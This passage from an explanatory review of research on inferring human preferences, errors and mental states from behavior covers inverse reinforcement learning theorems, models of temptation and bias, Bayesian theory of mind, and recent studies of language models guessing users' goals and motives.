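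The test used 463 American shares and a simulated user who disliked risk. In the noisiest condition, the simulation altered the user's clicks at random in half the rounds. The eight shares that the system ranked highest were still, on average, about two places from their correct positions, compared with about 19 for the best competing method that learned from clicks. But apart from the random errors, the simulated user behaved as the system assumed, judging shares by their past returns and clicking according to expected utility. The test therefore shows that the system can recover a utility function from such a user, but not that real users behave this way.

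There is some reason to doubt that people choose rationally. In the search experiment by Joachims and colleagues, judges preferred the page that people had clicked later more often than the one they had clicked earlier. We can also infer little about people's ranking from the order of their clicks if they just work down a list. Wei and Liu suggest experiments with real users as a next step.

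## What if people's errors are unknown as well as their preferences?

If we assume that people choose rationally, we will conclude that someone who eats a whole bag of potato chips wanted to eat the whole bag. But they may have wanted only a handful and been unable to stop. To allow for this, an analyst has to know what errors the person makes, and often the only evidence of those errors is the same behavior used to infer the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that errors and preferences can't both be inferred from behavior alone, even with unlimited observation and a preference for simple explanations.

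### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ when $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann give the analyst a large advantage by assuming that the whole policy is already known, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

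Suppose a person's policy is to eat another chip while any are left and then throw the bag away. This policy is compatible with a love of chips and a planner that makes no mistakes. It is also compatible with a wish to stop after a handful and a planner that always eats food within reach. By Theorem 1 in the paper, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The person could therefore want to lose weight or learn Greek, and some planner would still produce the same behavior.

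When people choose rationally, an observer can often reduce the ambiguity by seeing them in more environments. That doesn't help here, because the theorem holds even for a policy that covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a helper, such as the smart pantry that Kleinberg and colleagues imagined, has to act for a person whose reward function it does not know. The helper's regret is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the helper's policy $\sigma$ earns:

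$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) = V^*_R - V^{\sigma}_R.$$

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy $\sigma$ there is some reward function under which

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 \max_{\sigma',R'} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R').$$

No policy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret. If a policy earns $V$ under the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, it earns $-V$ under the negative of that function. Its two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one must be half the gap or more.

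In the simplest case, the pantry either stocks chips or leaves the shelf empty. One of these is worth 1 to the owner and the other −1, but the pantry has no information about which is which. If it always stocks chips, its regret is 0 or 2. If it decides by a fair coin toss, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other policy guarantees less.

### Three explanations that always fit

This is a worst-case result, and an analyst might hope to do better by ignoring far-fetched reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy but that no sensible observer would accept.

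| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Every chip was exactly what the person wanted |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Every chip was the worst choice available |
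| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person ate by reflex and wanted nothing |

Let $R_\pi(s,a) = 1$ if $\pi(s) = a$ and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner $p_g$ picks the action that maximizes $R(s,a)$, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. If we define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then the two minus signs cancel and $-p_g(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. The indifferent planner returns $\pi$ by definition.

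All three pairs predict that the owner will finish the bag, but they differ on what the pantry should do. Under the greedy pair, the pantry should let the owner carry on as before. Under the anti-greedy pair, it should do whatever it can to stop them, and under the indifferent pair, it makes no difference what the pantry does.

### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists usually exclude far-fetched explanations with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$. A program that produces the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$," to produce the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that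 ignores the reward and adding a reward of zero. If these steps add at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for every compatible pair, where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the steps take 100, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100. The same argument works for the other two.

Negating both parts of a pair adds just as little complexity. If $(p,R)$ is the explanation a sensible observer would give, $(-p,-R)$ fits the same behavior and is longer by little more than two minus signs. It describes someone who hates everything the observer thinks they love and consistently acts against their own wishes.

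The steps of the argument are not equally secure.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| No policy guarantees less than half the worst regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest compatible pair | Proved for programming languages that can express the steps briefly |
| Negating planner and reward adds almost nothing | Proved under the same condition |
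| The pair that people would find reasonable is much longer | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

The condition on the language is necessary because someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes pages to write. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages can express these steps briefly.

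To support the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair must contain a great deal of information about errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as an error also vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. Finally, people have tried for thousands of years to separate human reason from human error, and nobody has found a simple method.

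One critic objected that these arguments show only that the reasonable pair is complex, while the conjecture needs it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If people's brains combine something like wants with something like planning, the shortest program for their behavior might be the reasonable pair itself, and the degenerate pairs would all be slightly longer. The critic added that the argument would work equally well against using simplicity in physics, though few people think simplicity is useless there. A physicist could explain every event by a "law" that lists all the events in order, and this list would be little longer than the shortest program that generates them.

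Defenders of the paper reply that a reasonable pair also produces a measure of how far each action falls short of the person's wishes, which requires additional information unless there is a simple way to calculate it from the policy. That is plausible, but as the critic points out, nobody has ruled out such a simple way, so the conjecture remains open. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, makes a stronger reply to the analogy with physics. If two physical theories make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one an engineer uses, but a helper who uses $-R$ instead of $R$ will do the opposite of what the person wants.

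Even if the critic is right about the conjecture, the negated pair remains a problem. In the standard version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so 100 extra bits would be enough to dismiss a degenerate pair. But the reasonable pair and the negated pair may differ by only a few bits, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language. The choice of programming language is a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes chips.

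Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which takes barely any longer to run than the policy. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both very short.

### Looking inside the planner

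An observer who could see how a person reaches decisions would have more evidence than the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice's hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust his confident manner.

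Suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both versions take the same action, but we can tell from the code which one is running.

This only works if the variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain, and without labels an analyst could swap the names "belief" and "preference" in a diagram of the mechanism and the diagram would still fit. An analyst can therefore have one of three levels of access: to behavior alone, to the mechanism that produces it, or to both the mechanism and the meaning of its parts. Brain recordings might reveal the mechanism, but to name its parts a researcher would have to assume something about beliefs and preferences,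 for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs do.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative when they concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and observing behavior cannot supply them. In the chips example, an analyst might assume that calm choices in a shop reflect a person's aims better than late-night choices on the sofa. Someone who buys only small bags and always finishes them then appears to want to eat less. If the analyst assumes the reverse, the same person appears to love chips and to be irrationally stingy in shops. The analyst could not tell which assumption is right by collecting more records of what the person buys and eats.

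People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, and hope that a few of these, plus enough data, would let a machine make the same judgments.

The choice of assumptions also determines what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their usual way of acting leads to high regret. A misleading advertisement is a mild example. The company may treat the resulting purchases as proof that customers like the product, which would be correct under the greedy pair. An awkward consequence of their definition is that a machine serving the reward function of someone who plans imperfectly can do better by taking decisions away from that person. The formal model does not represent the value of deciding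 for oneself.

### Inferring temptation and false beliefs

One approach is to list some errors people are known to make and infer their size along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and a step of one day, \$100 now is worth more than \$110 tomorrow, which counts as only \$55. But \$110 in 31 days counts as \$3.44, which is more than the \$3.23 for \$100 in 30 days. A person who discounts this way will plan to wait for the \$110, then change their mind on day 30 and take the \$100.

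In their main example, Alice sets out toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way, and eats there. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her, the donut shop is five steps from her starting point, and the cafe is two steps further on. If a meal at the cafe is worth $V$, she sets out for it only if

$$\frac{V}{1+7} > \frac{10}{1+5},$$

so $V$ is more than 13.3. At the door of the donut shop, she gives in only if $V/(1+2) < 10$, so $V$ is less than 30. Although Alice ate a donut, the model concludes that she values the cafe between 1.3 and three times as much. This assumes that she fails to foresee the temptation. Someone who did foresee it might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

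Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise after a walk. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two walks and took a detour to the cafe on the third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

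Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but a rule that equates the most frequent choice with the preferred one would have predicted a quite different result. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of single walks and often mentioned false beliefs, such as the agent not knowing that a shop was closed. Both the people and the program rated these explanations as more plausible than temptation, which explains such a walk only if the values fall within a narrow range.

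These tests show that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but they can't show that its conclusions are true, because the agent was a drawing on a map and had no preferences. The program also makes the normative assumption that the value before discounting is what the agent really wants and that the pull of the nearby donut is a bias.

### Learning the errors from many tasks

A list of known errors may omit the one a person makes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They mention a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, when the student actually underestimated the work.

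Theorem 1 rules out learning the planner without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because someone who always minimizes their reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the analyst already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

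The experiment used simulated people who moved around grids with seven good or bad squares. There were twelve kinds, including rational, short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random noise. A neural network learned how they planned, and the team then used the network to infer their rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. Each method's score was the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

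| What the method assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is rational apart from noise | 80% |
| Rewards known for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 90% |
| Planner learned from a nearly rational starting point | 86% |
| Planner learned with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with a further assumption to guide it. In the last row, where the simulated people were perfectly rational, the method without a starting point predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the method that started from near-rationality. Yet the rewards inferred by the first method were almost worthless to the people they were supposed to describe, so an analyst who compared the two methods by how well they predicted behavior would have chosen the wrong one.

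The neural network was also an imperfect substitute for an exact planner. For rational people, an exact formula scored 98% and the learned planner about 87%. Shah and colleagues say that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning, although by these averages learning gained about ten points over the noisy-rational assumption, which is nearly as much. They recommend a compromise between learning everything and assuming a specific bias. They also concede that people probably plan differently in different areas of life, which would weaken the assumption all their methods depend on.

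### When errors are informative

People's errors can make their preferences easier to infer if the analyst understands those errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who may or may not care much about speed. A far-sighted driver merges between two other cars in either case, so the merge doesn't show how much the driver cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to pass the car in front by going off the road, while one who cares less merges, so the analyst can infer the preference from what the short-sighted driver does.

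In a simulation with four possible sets of preferences, guessing would give the true set a probability of 25%. After observing drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the program still gave the true set about 25% on average, but this rose to about 50% for drivers who planned only three steps ahead. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some cases rational behavior contains no information about the reward, while some irrational behavior identifies it completely. In simulated decision problems, seven of the eight types of error they studied were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

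The program was given the type and strength of the driver's error. When Chan and colleagues instead had it assume that people with systematic biases were rational apart from noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. Giving it the type of error but not the exact strength often led to better conclusions than the noisy-rational assumption did. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

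Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations because nobody can check such inferences in real people. A researcher could ask people what they want and compare the answers with their behavior, but would need a theory of people's errors to know whether to trust the answers. The simulation results therefore show how much an analyst would gain from the right model of errors, but not how to find that model.

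### Limiting what people may care about

Economists can also detect errors by restricting what may count as a reason for a decision. The economist Ashesh Rambachan applies this method to decisions that depend on predictions, such as whether a judge releases a defendant before trial. Suppose a judge wants to detain people who would miss their court date. Of the young defendants the judge releases, 30% miss it, and of the older defendants the judge detains, 20% would have. If missed court dates may count as a reason but age itself may not, the judge's predictions must be inaccurate. A judge with accurate predictions would apply the same risk limit to everyone, so the people released could not be riskier on average than those detained.

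The 20% figure is counterfactual, because the detained defendants had no chance to miss court. Researchers can bound it when courts assign cases to judges at random, since a more lenient judge will have released some similar people. But the conclusion also depends on the restriction about age. If the judge thinks jail does more harm to the young, the same decisions may contain no error. The restriction is a normative assumption, with the advantage that it is explicit enough for others to dispute.

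### When the assumed errors are slightly wrong

Any such assumption will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake changes the result. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, though they had to construct the biases for that purpose. For example, suppose a user never wants to see an upsetting video but opens it by accident once in every 1,000 times it appears. An analyst who uses the logit rule, with $\beta = 1$ and no allowance for slips, will estimate that skipping the video is worth $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ more to the user than opening it. The analyst would get the same estimate if the true difference were 20 or 200, even though the model of the user is wrong about only one choice in 1,000.

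More encouragingly, Hong and Bhatia also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model leads to better inferences. The thumb example suggests a case where one might expect this. If a user opens a video 30% of the time, and slips raise this to 30.1%, the estimated difference in value changes by only 0.005.

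Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are less optimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they observe that the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications, and look for the exact conditions under which each would still give an acceptable answer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they analyze how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, including when the model has the right form but the wrong parameter values. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

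The discount factor $\gamma$ from the language-lesson example is a parameter of this kind. Suppose a user is indifferent between a funny clip, worth 1 now, and a language course that pays off 50 steps later. The course's payoff must then be worth $1/\gamma^{50}$. If the user's true discount factor is 0.99, this is about 1.65. An analyst who assumes 0.95 will get about 13, so a 4% error in the discount factor produces an estimate almost eight times the true value. Each discount factor, paired with its estimate of the payoff, predicts that the user will choose the course half the time.

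## How do people read one another's minds, and can language models do the same?

Behavior fits many combinations of beliefs, desires and errors, yet people draw definite conclusions about one another's minds dozens of times a day. When we see someone pat their pockets outside a locked front door, we conclude right away that they want to get in and think they have lost their keys. Psychologists have worked out in some detail how people might do this. People can reach definite conclusions because they bring many assumptions to what they see, but testing whether those conclusions are true requires a different kind of experiment.

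### Planning in reverse

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that an observer has a rough idea of how people plan to get what they want, and works backward from what someone does to what they want. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) applied this approach to beliefs and desires together. The fullest version is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017).

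In the main example, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit a hungry student's campus, which has only two parking spots for them, so at least one truck is always missing. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted Mexican food, least wanted Lebanese, and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck. They can't have used a rule such as "people want what they walk toward," because the Mexican truck never appears in the animation.

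The model reaches the same answer with Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\ \propto\ \Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

The last factor is the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of a situation $S$, initial beliefs $B_0$ and desires $D$ before the student moves. The other factors, from right to left, describe what he sees ($P$) from where he stands, how this changes his beliefs from $B_0$ to $B_1$, and how likely he is to take action $A$ given his new beliefs and his desires. On the left-hand side, $B$ stands for both $B_0$ and $B_1$. The factor for actions is a planner in which people try to get what they want with little walking but occasionally make mistakes, which are modeled with the logit rule.

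A small example with invented numbers shows how the steps work. A student who likes Mexican food best values it at 10, Korean at 6 and Lebanese at 2. A student who likes Lebanese best values it at 10, Korean at 6 and Mexican at 2. A student who likes Korean best values it at 10 and the other two at 4. Each student thinks either that there is an 80% chance of finding the Mexican truck behind the building and a 20% chance of finding the Lebanese one, or the reverse. The observer starts by treating these six combinations of preference and belief as equally likely. The effort of looking behind the building subtracts 2 from the value of the meal, and walking back subtracts another 2.

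A student who loves Mexican food and expects to find it would get 6 by stopping at the Korean truck. Walking on is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 - 2 = 6.8,$$

where the 4 is the value of coming back for Korean food if he is wrong. With $\beta = 1$, the logit rule gives a 69% chance that he walks on. If he expects the Lebanese truck instead, the chance is 6%. For a student who loves Korean food it is 2%, whatever he expects. Applying Bayes' rule after each of the two moves gives these probabilities.

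| | At the start | After he passes the Korean truck | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite is Mexican | 33% | 49% | 95% |
| Favorite is Lebanese | 33% | 49% | 0.3% |
| Favorite is Korean | 33% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected the Mexican truck | 50% | 50% | 90% |

When the student passes the Korean truck, the observer learns that he hopes for something better, but not what it is. The observer can tell what he likes and what he expected once he turns away from the Lebanese truck. As Chisholm and Geach pointed out, different beliefs can still explain the same behavior when paired with different desires, but few combinations of belief and desire make both moves sensible.

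The answer also depends on the planner. If the student didn't mind walking, the same path would leave a 38% chance that Korean food was his favorite and he was just curious. Only a normative assumption rules out the possibility that he hates Mexican food and always acts against his own wishes.

### What the model was fitted to

In the first 2017 experiment, participants watched many animations of this kind, then rated how much the agent wanted each food and what he initially believed was in the far spot. The second experiment tested whether people could also infer the state of the world from someone's movements. For example, if a student walks around the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck behind it that he likes better than the Korean one.

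Baker and colleagues report that the model matched people's ratings closely in both experiments. They compared it with three simpler models. In one, the student always knew where the trucks were, and in another, walking took no effort. The third converted the student's movements directly into ratings, using 10 adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The comparison showed that each part of the full model contributed to the fit. Richardson, Baker and colleagues report in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* that the 2011 model also explained adults' judgments well.

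The agent on the screen had no real desires, so this experiment, like the donut-shop tests by Evans and colleagues, shows how observers think but not whether they are right. Baker and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that best fitted the participants' judgments, so if people wrongly believe that others act very consistently, the fitted model will contain the same mistake.

Patrício and Jamshidnejad add that earlier models of this type leave out emotion, personality and bias, and that the experiments are much simpler than real life. A real student might have walked past the Korean truck because he owed money to someone in the line. An observer who considers only food preferences would still conclude with 95% confidence that he wanted Mexican food.

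### How accurate people are

In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley published 25 experiments on whether people read minds better when they try to see things from the other person's point of view. In most of the tasks, participants judged something the researchers could check, such as whether a smile was genuine, whether someone was lying, or which activities the participant's spouse would enjoy. Perspective-taking did not consistently improve accuracy, and if anything lowered it slightly, although most people expected it to help. In the final experiment, participants became more accurate when they could talk to the other person first.

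These experiments tested whether trying harder helps, and people may already have been fairly accurate without extra effort. But the results fit the idea that reading minds is difficult because people lack information. Someone who imagines being their spouse doesn't gain new evidence, as they would by asking a question.

The objection is right about the person at the front door. Observers know what doors and keys are for, they have been locked out themselves, and few other explanations are plausible. They can also offer help and find out at once if they were wrong. A recommender that has recorded that a user finished a video is in a worse position, and so are people who wonder why a friend was quiet at dinner. These people may feel sure of the reason and never find out they were wrong.

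### Rewarding a model for explaining actions

Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people explain one another's behavior, so they may have picked up many of the assumptions that human observers use. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small models to infer goals without anyone labeling the true ones. The model watches a person act and proposes several hypotheses $m_i$ about the person's goal, with probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one. Its reward is

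$$R = \sum_i q_i\left[\log P(a\mid m_i,s) + \log P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first term is higher when the hypotheses make the observed actions $a$ likely in the situation $s$, and the second is higher when the hypotheses were plausible before the actions were observed. The last term is higher when the model spreads probability across more hypotheses.

For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when each $q_i$ equals the probability given by Bayes' rule. Training therefore teaches the model to do inverse planning quickly, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example, where enjoyment and anger explained a finished video equally well, the model's reward would be highest if it kept their probabilities at the starting ratio of 5 to 3.

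In a simple grid world, Zhang and colleagues gave all goals the same prior and used a planner to calculate how likely the actions were. In a simulated household, they used a language model to estimate both how plausible each goal was and how well that goal explained the actions. They needed the plausibility estimate because a goal of moving every object in the house would explain picking up any of them. The trained model therefore needs no labels for mental states, but its common sense comes from a model trained on human writing.

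The test measured whether a helper could finish household tasks faster by guessing what someone was trying to do, such as setting a table. The benchmark specifies the goal, so each guess has a correct answer. A helper guided by a small model, Qwen3-4B, sped up simulated people by 2.3% before this training and 19.1% after it. When 12 people from Johns Hopkins University did tasks from the same test set, the speedup was 19.7%. Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4% without the training, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

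In the simulation, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model could keep only one hypothesis, but only to 17.0% when it treated all goals as equally plausible. Keeping several hypotheses therefore mattered more here than knowing which goals were likely. That may be because household goals come from a short list and people's actions soon reveal them. The test included no cases where people acted out of habit and later regretted it.

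### Labels for what searchers think

Search logs don't come with a known goal to check inferences against. *Beyond the Click* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) used language models to add more than 530,000 labels to about 50,000 sessions of web search, technical questions on Stack Overflow, and film ratings on MovieLens. The labels are of six kinds, taken from a theory that compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. For example, "poor scent" means that the results look unhelpful, and "foraging success" means that the person has found what they needed. One model proposed a label for each action, and GPT-4o, in separate roles, challenged the label and made the final decision.

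Three PhD students labeled 500 sessions by hand and agreed with one another fairly well. The system's labels matched theirs 92.4% of the time, but this figure is probably too high for new sessions, because Zerhoudi and Granitzer adjusted the system's instructions on the same 500 sessions until it reached that level, and took some of their worked examples from that set. More importantly, the students also had to infer what searchers were thinking from the records. One searcher might read the answer in the preview under the first result and close the browser, while another might give up in frustration, both without clicking on anything. Their records could look identical because the web search data doesn't include the results pages, so the students and the language models could agree on the wrong label.

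Zerhoudi and Granitzer also tested whether the labels help predict what users do next, and compared them with the same labels shuffled within each session. This control is strict because shuffling preserves the number of satisfied moments in a session. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of whether a MovieLens user's next rating would be high scored 0.667 without labels, 0.709 with labels in their original order and 0.703 with shuffled ones, so the order added very little. On Stack Overflow and the web searches, labels in their original order did slightly worse on average than shuffled ones.

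The first model also read the whole session before labeling any of it, so a label could reflect what the user did later. On MovieLens, a rating of four or five stars was the sign of "foraging success," so that label is little more than another name for the rating. Zerhoudi and Granitzer are careful to describe the labels as inferences, not measurements.

### Guesses and reported thoughts

A better comparison would be with what users say they were thinking. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to do everyday tasks with one of 20 chatbots. As they chatted, the participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies, which produced 10,174 notes. One person asked for help preparing for a trip in a message that looked like any other travel question, but wrote in a note that they were anxious because they had little experience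 of traveling abroad.

Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to infer the notes from the conversations. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each guess matched the real note. The average rating was 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The models did worse on reactions even though they usually had access to the user's next message.

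These scores don't prove that the models misunderstood people. A guess can be right in substance but mention different details from a hurried note, and another person reading the conversations might do no better. The notes are also incomplete, and writing them may have changed what participants thought. But a further test suggests that the notes contained information missing from the conversations. When predicting a user's next message, the models scored an average of 21.6 out of 100 from the conversation alone and 30.6 when they could also read the notes.

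Jin and colleagues say the scores are low partly because several reasons or reactions fit the same conversation. A newer model may do better, but it can't distinguish users who write the same words for different reasons if it has only the conversation to go on. Suppose 70% of people who ask for a packing list are simply organized and 30% are anxious. A model that has learned this from human writing will be most accurate if it always guesses "organized", but it will then be wrong about every anxious person. Common sense learned from text is a prior, and it works best for people who resemble those in the text.

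### Keeping several explanations

A system can at least avoid settling on the most common explanation too early. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes that personalized systems keep several hypotheses about a user's mind and revise their confidence in each as evidence arrives. In one example, a robot helps an elderly person with daily medication, and the person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills. The robot would keep open the possibilities that the person thinks they have already taken them, has forgotten or is unsure, or is avoiding the subject. It would then ask politely whether they have taken them, whereas an ordinary system might record that the person is bad at taking medicine.

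The question is a sensible next step, but the answer may be ambiguous. If the person says yes, they may believe it or may just want to end the conversation. If the robot counts the pills and finds one too many, it learns that the answer was false but not whether the person was mistaken or evasive. Gena describes the proposal as a conceptual foundation and reports no empirical tests. The proposal also doesn't specify how the system should calculate its confidence, so anyone who builds it would need to supply a forward model and priors.

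### When users agree with an inferred motive

More ambitious systems try to tell people things about themselves that they may not have noticed. In *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), software takes screenshots of everything a person does on a computer for at least four days. Language models turn the screenshots into factual observations, group each day's observations to infer motives, and then look for motives that recur across days. The same observation can support several conclusions. One participant checked Instagram likes, coding rankings and other people's salaries, and the system connected these and inferred that he judged himself by comparison with others.

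Evidence from several contexts is better than a single click, because an explanation has to fit all of it. But someone may check salaries before a job interview and coding rankings for fun, and a model searching for a shared motive can usually find one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system tends to overinterpret what people do.

Nine people tested the conclusions by rating statements about themselves. Some statements came from the new system and some from an earlier one that mostly reports facts, such as that a person is applying for PhD programs. They gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. On whether a statement revealed something important about who they were, the new system averaged 1.17 and the older one −0.37. The older system scored higher on accuracy, averaging 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the new one.

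Zhao and colleagues conclude that their system gives deeper insights "without sacrificing accuracy," because the accuracy gap was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). That conclusion is too strong, because a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two systems are equally accurate. The best estimate here is a loss of 0.42 points, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their test statistic, runs from a loss of about 0.9 points to a gain of less than 0.1. They also say they had expected the new system to be less accurate, since it interprets behavior as well as reporting it.

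It is also unclear what the accuracy ratings measure for statements about motives. People know whether they are applying for PhD programs, but it is harder for them to know whether they avoid career decisions out of fear. In a classroom demonstration from the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same text and told them it was an individual personality assessment. They rated it as very accurate, about 4.3 out of 5 on average. A statement such as "you are torn between your commitments and your love of learning" would probably seem accurate to many university students. Researchers could check for this by having participants also rate statements inferred from other people's screens. If participants rated these nearly as highly as the statements inferred from their own, their agreement would be weak evidence that the system had understood them.

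Users' objections can still reveal mistakes. One participant said that the system had watched her during spring break, so its statements about her didn't reflect her usual self. Another read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem, then agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad. His reaction shows that an inferred motive can also influence the beliefs it is supposed to describe. Disagreement doesn't prove an inference wrong either, since someone who does avoid difficult decisions may not want to admit it.

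In a separate study, 12 people used an assistant called Dawn that relied on these insights. They rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks. Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that the insights improved the proposals, but good proposals don't require a correct account of someone's motives. The system inferred that one student browsed social media to cope with difficult work, and Dawn offered to divide her report into small steps with scheduled breaks. She might have found that just as helpful if she had been browsing only because she was bored.

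## Which other behavioral signals narrow the possibilities?

A second behavioral signal helps only if we would expect it to differ between the candidate mental states. A student who browses social media to put off difficult work and one who browses out of boredom may both welcome a plan with scheduled breaks, so their approval doesn't show whether the plan was based on the right motive. The times when they open the app might, because a student who is avoiding work should open it mostly when a hard task is due, while a bored one should open it at any idle moment.

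By Bayes' rule, a new trace multiplies the odds of one mental state against another by how many times as likely the first is as the second to produce that trace. If both states are equally likely to produce it, as enjoyment and anger were with the finished video, their relative probability doesn't change.

### Adding a "like"

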